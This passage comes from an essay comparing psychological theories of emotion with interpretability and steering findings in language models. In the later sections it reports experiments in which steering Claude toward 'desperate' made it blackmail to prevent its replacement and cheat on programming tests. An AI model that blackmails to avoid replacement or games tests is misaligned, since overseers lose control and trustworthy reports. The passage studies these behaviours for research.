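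Oatley and Johnson-Laird define an emotion as more intense when more of the system is in its mode and is locked into it more firmly. If fear puts 30 of 100 modules in its mode on one occasion and 80 on another, the second fear is more intense. So how global an emotion is may be a matter of degree. The theory is a sketch, however. Oatley and Johnson-Laird write that researchers would have to simulate the modules to specify fully how the system works. They also only guess at what carries the signals in the brain, suggesting non-specific nerve pathways for quick responses and chemical transmission, perhaps by peptides, for longer ones.

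Psi theory has a few adjustable settings instead of a fixed list of modes. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner developed it, and Bach (2009), in *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence PSI*, presented it as an architecture that combines emotion and motivation with perception and reasoning. Dörner, Schaub and Detje, in *Das Leben von Ψ*, build all of its information processing from one kind of element, an idealized neuron, so emotion needs no special component. According to Bach, Bauer and Vuine, the basic emotions are configurations of parameters that determine how the system thinks. Bach (2015) shows four such parameters: arousal, resolution, selection threshold and securing rate.

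Arousal is the system's general readiness to act, and the securing rate is how often it checks its surroundings. Resolution is how much detail it uses when it perceives, remembers and plans. A planner that normally considers five options at each of three steps has 5³ = 125 possible plans. If lower resolution leaves it with two options per step, it has only 2³ = 8. The planner then decides much faster but may miss the best plan. Lower resolution would also make its perception coarser.

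The selection threshold is how much stronger a new motive must be to replace the current one. If the current motive has a strength of 6 and a rival has a strength of 8, the rival takes over when the threshold is 1 but not when it is 3. An emotion that raises this threshold makes the system harder to interrupt, which is the opposite of what emotion does in Simon's theory. Anger often seems to work this way, as when someone keeps pulling at a stuck door instead of looking for another.

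In the architecture Bach describes in *A Framework for Emergent Emotions, Based on Motivation and Cognitive Modulators* (2012), no part has to represent fear itself. Bach contrasts this architecture with appraisal models, which describe how emotional agents behave but explain little about how emotion works inside them.

Suppose fear consists of high arousal, low resolution and frequent checks of the surroundings. A researcher would find no single fear unit, but could recognize fear from the combined values of these three parameters. The values take up almost no space in the system, but changing them alters every process that uses them.

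### Subsystems that change together

A change can be widespread without being broadcast. In the psychologist Klaus Scherer's component process model, an emotion involves five subsystems: appraisal of events, bodily responses such as heart rate, motivation, outward expression, and feeling. Appraisal is a series of checks on whether an event is new, whether it is pleasant, whether it affects the person's goals, whether the person can cope with it, and whether it fits their standards. The results alter the other subsystems, and changes there can in turn affect the appraisal.

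The five subsystems normally run fairly independently. Scherer reserves the word "emotion" for an episode in which all or most of them change in a synchronized way, in response to an event that matters to the person. A man who climbs the stairs, squints into the sun and starts to want lunch shows changes in bodily response, expression and motivation, but these don't count as an emotion because they have separate causes. If he then meets a snarling dog, that one event will make all three change together.

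To test this model, researchers would have to measure how closely the subsystems follow each other over time, not just how active each one is.

### A crash in the next room

Suppose a woman alone at home is planning a train trip through three cities. She has compared two routes when she hears glass break in the next room. She goes to look, finds that her cat has knocked over a vase, and sits down again a few minutes later.

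In Simon's theory, a noticing process that runs alongside her planning detects a loud, unexpected sound. It interrupts the planning program and starts a new one, whose goals are to find out what happened and to get out if necessary. The new program ends when she sees the cat. The interruption has not changed how she plans, so if she resumes planning, she can compare the remaining routes just as she compared the first two.

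In Oatley and Johnson-Laird's theory, the sound threatens her constant background goal of staying safe. An emotion signal spreads through her modules before she has worked out what the sound means. It activates the modules for listening, watching and preparing to escape, and switches off others, perhaps including those for comparing timetables. Seeing the cat changes her judgment of the event, but the mode may last a while longer. Back at her desk, she still notices every creak and may overlook a tight connection she would normally catch.

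Simon's theory could also explain why she is distracted, because memories can interrupt too. Each time she remembers the crash, she would stop planning, then resume. But the theory predicts that she would plan as well as before between these interruptions. If her planning is worse even when she is not thinking about the crash, that favors a lasting mode. A researcher who measured only how quickly she reacted to the sound could not tell the two theories apart.

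### Small sources and wide effects

These theories are mainly about effects, which are separate from their source and from the information that triggers the source. Sloman's alarm mechanism, for example, takes information from all over the system and can redirect the whole system, but the mechanism itself could be a small module.

One such source in the brain is the locus coeruleus, a nucleus in the brainstem. It contains tens of thousands of the human brain's approximately 86 billion neurons. Its fibers reach nearly all of the cortex and many deeper regions, where they release noradrenaline, a neuromodulator that changes how neurons respond to their other inputs. The nucleus becomes more active when an animal is alert or under stress. This fits Oatley and Johnson-Laird's suggestion that simple, non-specific signals could change the state of a whole system.

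The locus coeruleus shows that a tiny fraction of a network can influence most of the rest, but the comparison has limits. Many brain regions send signals to the locus coeruleus, so its activity can depend on widespread processing. Noradrenaline affects neurons differently depending on their receptors, so its wide release does not produce a uniform change. The nucleus also helps regulate waking and attention in general, so it isn't an emotion center.

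Such a source can change processing without containing much information. Suppose a distant source multiplies a neuron's normal response by a gain g, and two inputs normally produce responses of 4 and 2. If g rises from 1 to 1.5, the responses become 6 and 3, and the difference between them grows from 2 to 3. A source that raised the same gain for a million neurons would increase such differences in all of them, whatever they represented.

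Adding 1 to each response would instead give 5 and 3, and the difference would still be 2. But addition can also change processing if later parts of the system have thresholds. With a threshold of 2.5, only the first response normally gets through, but both do after the addition.

The reverse also holds: many units may represent an emotion without having wide effects. Suppose 10,000 units each hold a small part of the information that a character is afraid, and the system uses this information only to choose the word "afraid". Removing the information would mean silencing thousands of units, but attention, planning and memory would carry on as before. This gives four possibilities:

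| | Affects one output | Affects many processes |
|---|---|---|
| Few units | A unit that only changes the tone of a sentence | An alarm module, or a nucleus that releases a neuromodulator |
| Many units | A widely shared label that only chooses a word | Subsystems that drive each other into a common state |

The number of components that write to a direction determines its row in this table, but the theories are mostly about the column. So finding that a few neurons control a model's emotional tone would not rule out a global state, and finding a direction that thousands of components write to would not establish one.

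Synchrony alone doesn't show whether it has one source or many, although Scherer's model may suggest many because its subsystems influence each other. Two clocks may keep the same time because each corrects the other or because both receive the same radio signal. To find out which, one would have to cut the connection between them or switch off the transmitter.

### Four requirements to test

The theories suggest four properties to look for in any system that might have emotion-like states.

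A state has reach if it alters several processes that otherwise do separate jobs, such as perception, memory search and choosing an action. Altering several outputs of a single process is not enough. Simon's theory requires the least reach, because an interrupt only has to take over the main program.

A state also changes how processing runs if the system handles the same material differently, for example by searching fewer options or attending to a narrower part of a scene. The test material should be unrelated to the emotion, because the danger itself may explain why a frightened planner makes different choices about an escape route. The state is a more likely explanation if the planner also considers fewer options when it schedules a meeting.

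Persistence means that the effects outlast the event that caused them. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) describes emotions as lasting longer than a reflex but ending sooner than a mood. Tests for persistence have to rule out repeated reminders, which could keep producing the same effects without any lasting state.

Finally, a state has priority if it can displace what the system is doing. In Psi theory, a high selection threshold protects the current activity from displacement, so the opposite effect is worth testing too. In Oatley and Johnson-Laird's theory, happiness is an exception because it favors continuing the current plan.

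The theories differ in which of these properties they require:

| Theory | Reach | Change in how processing runs | Persistence | Priority over current activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon's interrupt | Only through control of the main program | No | No, the response can end once it meets the urgent need | Yes |
| Oatley and Johnson-Laird's modes | Yes, and more of it in stronger emotions | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for happiness |
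| Sloman's alarms and layers | Yes, for alarms | Possible, but not in every case | Mainly in tertiary emotions | Yes |
| Psi theory's settings | Yes | Yes, this is the core of the theory | As long as the settings stay changed | A matter of degree, which the selection threshold controls |
| Scherer's synchronized subsystems | Yes, all or most of the five | Yes, the subsystems become coordinated | For the length of the episode | Common, but not part of the definition |

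## Which finding fits those theories better?

The finding that emotion lies along widely used directions fits the architectural theories better, but this is because of what researchers measured, not the number of units involved. Researchers who steered along emotion directions looked at choices, plans and judgments, while those who silenced or amplified neurons mostly looked at the tone of a text or the accuracy of an emotion label. Neither group has shown that an emotion changes how a model handles unrelated material, or that such a change lasts.

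| Requirement | A few neurons and heads | A direction across many layers |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Possible, but most tests covered only tone and emotion labels | Good evidence for several kinds of decision, weaker evidence for separate processes |
| Change in how processing runs | Untested | Possible in principle, with indirect evidence from one model |
| Persistence | Untested | No lasting activity found, but the model can re-read earlier tokens |
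| Priority | Untested | Steering changes which goal wins, but no test has interrupted a task midway |

### How far an emotion signal reaches

A small source could have wide effects in a transformer. In Llama-3.2-3B, a neuron in the tenth of 28 layers adds its vector to the residual stream, which feeds 18 later layers with 432 attention heads and more than 147,000 neurons. If a few early neurons produced an anger signal, and heads involved in several emotions carried it to later tokens, this would resemble Sloman's alarm mechanism. The heads selected for different emotions in Llama overlap, which would fit this account, although chance explains much of the overlap.

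But later layers may not use a signal that is available to them. Wang and colleagues measured only the emotional tone of the text their circuits produced, so an alarm would have given the same result as a mechanism that only makes the model use angry words.

A unit's depth also limits its reach. The 256 fear neurons Zhou found in Qwen2.5-VL-7B were in the last 11 of its 28 layers, so even the earliest could influence only the ten layers after it. These neurons helped the model label frightening images but had almost no effect on its judgments of earthquake-damaged buildings. Zhou also looked for neurons that respond differently to unsafe buildings, and only one of these was a fear neuron, about as many as expected by chance. These results are evidence against wide reach for the fear neurons. But Zhou chose them for how selectively they respond, not for what they write to the residual stream,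 so the best case for a small source remains untested.

The evidence is better for directions. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, steering along them changed the model's preferences and how often it resorted to blackmail, cheated on programming tasks or agreed with mistaken users. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán et al., 2026) compares these directions to the broadcasts in global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when many specialized processes receive it at once. On this reading, the "desperate" direction summarizes the situation and affects whatever the model does next.

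Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, draws a more cautious conclusion from the same experiments. Steering shows that the model uses the directions, but it doesn't show that they coordinate appraisal, attention, memory and readiness to act, as emotions do. Under the theories, an emotion must affect processes that do separate jobs, and blackmail and cheating could both come from a single process that chooses actions.

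Zhou's building test comes closer to separating two processes. The model first wrote a structured report on the photographs of each building. It then judged the building's safety from that report, together with similar cases and inspection rules. Zhou added the fear direction in one stage or both:

| Stage with the fear direction | Rise in the share of unsafe buildings flagged |
|---|---|
| Both | 48.6 points |
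| Describing the photographs | 45.9 points |
| Judging from a fixed report | 2.7 points (one building) |

The fear direction changed how the model described what it saw but hardly affected its reasoning from a finished description. A frightened human inspector might be warier in both stages. The fixed reports may have left little room for doubt, but the result still suggests that the direction's effect is limited. A happiness direction of the same relative strength raised the share by only 2.7 points, so not every emotion direction has the effect. Zhou could not make the same comparison with sadness, because every positive strength tested made the model label nearly all images sad. The effect may therefore be common to negative emotions in general.

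A narrow effect on simple questions is not evidence against emotion having broad effects on a system. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports that steering another vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, changed the emotion it identified in 47% of face images but changed its answer about gender in only 2%. A frightened person can still tell a man from a woman, too. The theories predict changes in things like how much detail a system takes in or how many options it considers. Wrong answers to easy questions would more likely be a sign of damage.

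### Consistent directions and variable brains

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross make the most direct challenge to the Claude experiments. They argue that emotions both interpret a situation in light of its context and reorganize processing in response. They accept that Claude's directions partly do the first, since the directions follow the meaning of a conversation. But they object that a consistent direction for each emotion fits poorly with evidence that the same emotion produces different brain patterns in different people and on different occasions.

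Their main evidence is *The Brain Basis of Emotion*, a meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies by Lindquist, Wager and colleagues (2012). It found that categories such as fear and anger did not consistently or specifically activate distinct brain regions. Goldenberg and Gross also cite later work by Satpute and colleagues, which found that emotion representations in the brain are widely distributed and depend on context.

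Vytal and Hamann (2010) reached a different conclusion in an earlier meta-analysis, *Neuroimaging Support for Discrete Neural Correlates of Basic Emotions*. They found that fear, anger, disgust, sadness and happiness each had consistent patterns of regional brain activation, and they could tell the emotions apart in pairwise comparisons.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because distinguishing two emotions is an easier test for a brain region than being specific to one. If a region's average response is 5 for fear, 3 for anger and 1 for sadness, it helps distinguish every pair but is not specific to any of them. Both meta-analyses also compare the locations of activity, and each location contains a great many neurons, so they cannot show whether a fine-grained pattern across neurons recurs whenever someone is afraid. Such a pattern would be the closest counterpart of an emotion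 direction.

Reichman and colleagues cite both meta-analyses but draw support from the side that Goldenberg and Gross favor. They found that most neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are selective for emotion, and they interpret this as evidence for a constructionist account, in which emotions arise from general-purpose processes and have no dedicated regions. Even if their doubtful percentages are right, the result matches only half of that account, because the emotion directions were also consistent across texts. Directions from synthetic sentences and from human-written text had average cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.94 across the models. Emotion in these models may be spread over many neurons and still look much the same from one text to another, a consistency that Goldenberg and Gross consider unlike the brain.

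A consistent average direction does not mean that individual instances are alike, however. Suppose every frightening story produces a vector with two perpendicular parts. One part has length 1 and is the same for all stories. The other has length 2 and points in an unrelated direction each time. Any two stories then have a cosine similarity of only

1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2

Sofroniew and colleagues averaged 1,200 stories per emotion. In this example, averaging that many would shrink the variable part to 2/√1200, or about 0.06, and give the average a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the shared part. Averaging recovers whatever the instances have in common, even when most of each instance is different. For sentiment, Du and colleagues found a stable shared direction that left most of each individual difference unexplained.

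The first objection therefore does not show that Claude's representations are less variable than the brain's, but it is more persuasive as a warning against treating a direction as an emotion. Goldenberg and Gross suggest that the directions represent the meaning of emotion concepts, and Sofroniew and colleagues also describe them as representations of concepts. They disagree mainly about whether the effects of those concepts on behavior justify the term "functional emotions".

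The brain evidence does not settle which architecture an emotion needs either. Goldenberg and Gross say an emotion's physical form is unimportant and give collective fear as an example. When a group faces a threat, its attention can narrow and its decisions can speed up, although no single member has the whole state. They would accept a similar state in a language model as an emotion if it produced sustained changes across several systems.

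### Can an emotion direction redirect attention?

The second objection is that Claude's emotion directions change what the model produces without reorganizing how it works. Goldenberg and Gross write that each pass through the network has a fixed structure, with no narrowing of attention and no lasting shift in how the model weighs incoming information. The weights are fixed while a model runs, but attention also depends on the network's activity, and a short derivation shows that an emotion direction can change it.

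An attention head gives every token it can read a score. It multiplies the current token's stream, x_i, by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and multiplies the stream at token j, x_j, by a matrix W_K to get a key. The score is their dot product:

score(i, j) = (x_i W_Q) · (x_j W_K)

The head also divides by a constant, which the formula leaves out. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1, with each token's share proportional to e raised to its score. Adding a multiple α of an emotion direction v to the current token's stream changes the score to

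new score = old score + α (v W_Q) · (x_j W_K)

The added term depends on token j, so some tokens gain attention at the expense of others. Suppose "exit" and "carpet" have equal scores and each receives half of a head's attention. If a fear direction raises the score of "exit" by 2 and leaves "carpet" unchanged, "exit" now receives

e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88

The split changes from 50/50 to 88/12 without any change in the weights.

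Adding v to every key, by contrast, changes every score by the same amount, α (x_i W_Q) · (v W_K), which cancels when softmax computes the shares. Steering at every token, including the current one, adds another term, α² (v W_Q) · (v W_K), which is also the same for all tokens. Attention in that head therefore changes only through the query.

Steering only some tokens changes the tokens' relative attention scores. Sofroniew and colleagues steered only some tokens in their preference experiment, so part of the effect on Claude's choices could have come from a change in how much attention those tokens received.

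The derivation leaves out two features of most current models. First, the model rescales the stream to a standard length before it computes queries and keys. If v is perpendicular to the stream and half as long, adding it makes the stream about 12% longer, so rescaling shrinks the original content by about 11%. When this happens to both the query and the keys, the scores from that content shrink by 20%, which makes attention less focused. Any perpendicular vector of this length would have the same effect. The blackmail test used a vector 5% as long as the stream, which would shrink the scores by only about 0.25%.

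Second, many models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on each token's position. The added terms then vary with the distance between tokens, so the effect of adding the same vector to every key no longer cancels exactly.

Emotion directions can also change how strongly neurons respond to other information. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, each neuron's activation is the product of a gate and an input, both of which depend on the residual stream. If an emotion direction raises the gate without changing the input, it multiplies the neuron's response to any input, much like the gain changes that noradrenaline can produce in the brain.

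These calculations show that the network's fixed structure does not rule out changes in processing, but they do not show that emotions cause large or useful changes. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, recorded attention while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 200 replies to people describing emotional experiences. They counted a token in the person's message as emotional if its activity at layer 11 had a cosine similarity of at least 0.10 with the direction for that person's emotion. Emotional tokens received 1.89 times as much attention per token as the other tokens in the message, and attention to them was highest in layers 10 to 15.

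This does not show that an emotional state redirected attention. The model might attend to words that convey emotion because they often carry much of a message's meaning. The whole message also received only 5.8% of the attention, while nearly 80% went to the start-of-text marker and the chat template. Bollepally and colleagues did not steer the model. A more direct test would measure attention to the same neutral words with and without an added emotion direction, and none of the steering studies described so far reports this test.

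### Any direction could do this

Goldenberg and Gross could accept the derivation and still keep their objection. The algebra is the same whether v represents French, legal language or baseball, so redirecting attention does not make a direction emotional. They argue that Claude's emotion directions influence its text in the same way as any other feature of the context. Sofroniew and colleagues also say they do not mean to give emotion concepts a special status.

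This reply is good, but it replaces the claim that emotion directions cannot reorganize processing with the claim that they do so no more than other directions. To test the second claim, researchers could steer a model with equal strength along fear and along an unrelated direction, such as formality, while it schedules a meeting. They could then measure how widely its attention spreads and how many options it considers. If fear narrowed both and formality did not, the fear direction would have an effect that theories of emotion predict.

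However, the effects do not have to be unique to emotion. Psi theory uses the same settings for all thinking, emotional or not. If concentration and fear both narrowed a model's attention, fear could still count as an emotion in that theory.

Chandaria and colleagues raise the related concern that imitation alone would explain why the emotion directions exist. The directions came from stories, and a model that learned to imitate human writing would need to represent emotions anyway. There would be evidence of more than imitation if the "desperate" direction changed the model's strategy, for example by making it explore less and favor shortcuts. They consider the steering results suggestive but not yet conclusive.

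Zhou's results provide the closest evidence of a change in how processing runs. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, separates how well an observer can tell two cases apart from how much evidence the observer needs before giving a particular answer. Let H be the share of unsafe buildings that the model flags and F the share of other buildings that it wrongly flags. If z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve, then

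sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Adding the fear direction lowered the criterion from 1.35 to −0.16, so the model needed much less evidence to call a building unsafe. Sensitivity fell from 1.52 to 1.03, so the model also became worse at telling safe buildings from unsafe ones. We would expect fear to lower the threshold for seeing danger, but because the task was about danger, a direction that only made descriptions of danger more likely could have produced the same shift.

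The reports may show a broader change. With the fear direction added, the model named the same construction type as before for only 27 of the 65 buildings, although fear has no obvious bearing on whether a building is made of wood or brick. General disruption is a simpler explanation than a different way of looking at the photographs, because a random direction lowered sensitivity by 0.60, slightly more than the fear direction did.

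Goldenberg and Gross also expect emotions to speed up decisions. A direction could change how much the model writes before it acts, though it can't make a single pass faster in a standard transformer, since every token goes through the same layers. To measure the change, researchers could count the words of reasoning before each decision, including decisions unrelated to the emotion.

### Is re-reading a form of persistence?

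A transformer computes each neuron's activation anew from the residual stream at every token, and the same is true of an emotion score. An emotion can persist only if the model retrieves information about it from earlier tokens or the text keeps bringing it back. This is true whether the signal comes from three neurons or thousands, so persistence does not favor either finding.

Some of Claude's emotion scores rise and fall much like an emotional episode. In one programming task that Sofroniew and colleagues examined, the "desperate" score started low, rose as the model's attempts failed, and dropped after it found a way to cheat the tests. In a blackmail transcript, the score was high while the model weighed its options and fell when it answered an email praising its work. But each failed test gave the model a new reason for desperation, so the "desperate" score could rise in the programming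 task without a lasting state. The researchers looked for such a state and did not find one.

They suggested that the information might instead remain in the keys and values of earlier tokens, which models normally store to avoid recomputing them for each new token. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) argues that the stored keys and values together form an exact internal state of the model that each new token updates. On this view, a language model has a state that lasts beyond a single pass, even though its neuron activations don't carry over.

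This arguably satisfies the requirement. If a frightening message still affects a model's decisions a thousand words later, the effect has outlasted its cause, and it should not matter whether continuous activity or repeated retrieval maintained it. According to Chandaria and colleagues, Beckmann and Butlin found that models maintain their persona (the character they present to users) across a conversation by attending to their own earlier activity, and that editing the stored activity changes what a model says it is. An emotion might last in the same way.

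The objection is that a model can store a record of an emotion without being in an emotional mode. In Oatley and Johnson-Laird's theory, the emotion signal keeps the system in a particular mode while the system does other things. If a model retrieves fear only when fear is relevant to the next words, fear doesn't change how it handles everything else.

The architecture also prevents a signal from circulating indefinitely inside the network, whereas feedback connections in a brain allow this. A layer can read only what lower layers wrote at earlier tokens, so each time the model retrieves an emotion and writes it again, the new copy sits at least one layer higher. The signal can return to the first layer only as text the model has written, so Zare locates emotional dynamics in the loop between a model's outputs and its later inputs, not in a single pass.

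The evidence so far supports only the weaker kind of persistence, in which information about an emotion remains available. To test for the stronger kind, in which the emotion continues to alter unrelated processing, researchers could have a model read about a frightening event and then plan a series of meetings. If it considered fewer options than after a neutral event, they could replace the stored keys and values for the frightening passage, and any later ones that carry its influence, with those from the neutral version. If planning then returned to normal, this would show that retrieval had maintained the change. That would meet Psi theory's requirement, which depends on how long the settings stay changed, regardless of what keeps them changed.

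Some developers have added a lasting emotional state outside the language model. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) describes agents whose emotional tone reverses abruptly between turns, and attributes this to a lack of inertia. It gives them a separate emotional state that changes gradually. The combined system keeps this state between turns, but the language model receives it again in each prompt. With moderate inertia, the agents recovered from an emotional disturbance over several turns, but with too much inertia they became stuck.

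### Can an emotion take over from the current task?

The Claude experiments come closest to testing priority, because steering changed which of two competing goals the model pursued. Without steering, the model in the blackmail test usually decided that no email needed an answer. With "desperate" steering, it more often tried to prevent its replacement. One programming task required adding up a list of numbers faster than was possible on the computer without cheating. The model cheated in 30% of unsteered attempts. It always cheated when the researchers steered it toward "desperate" or away from "calm", and never when they steered it away from "desperate" or toward "calm".

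When Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model away from "nervous", it blackmailed more often and expressed few of the moral doubts that otherwise appeared in its reasoning. Activity along "nervous" may normally interrupt the model and help it reconsider a plan.

None of this is an interrupt in Simon's sense. The researchers steered throughout the blackmail test, so the added emotion was present before the model had a plan to abandon. The model might have chosen a different goal from the start, which requires no mechanism for displacing a goal it is already pursuing. The experiments on neurons and heads provide even less evidence of an interrupt, because Wang and colleagues asked the model for a single reply to an everyday event, and there was no other task for anger to displace.

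The same experiment could test both findings. Researchers would give a model a long neutral task, such as comparing train routes, and add a fear direction for a few dozen tokens in the middle. In a separate run, they would instead amplify the neurons that write most strongly to that direction, for as many tokens. If the model dropped the task to look for danger, the signal would have priority over the task. Researchers would also check whether the model later compared routes as carefully as before, which would help distinguish Simon's interrupt from a lasting mode.
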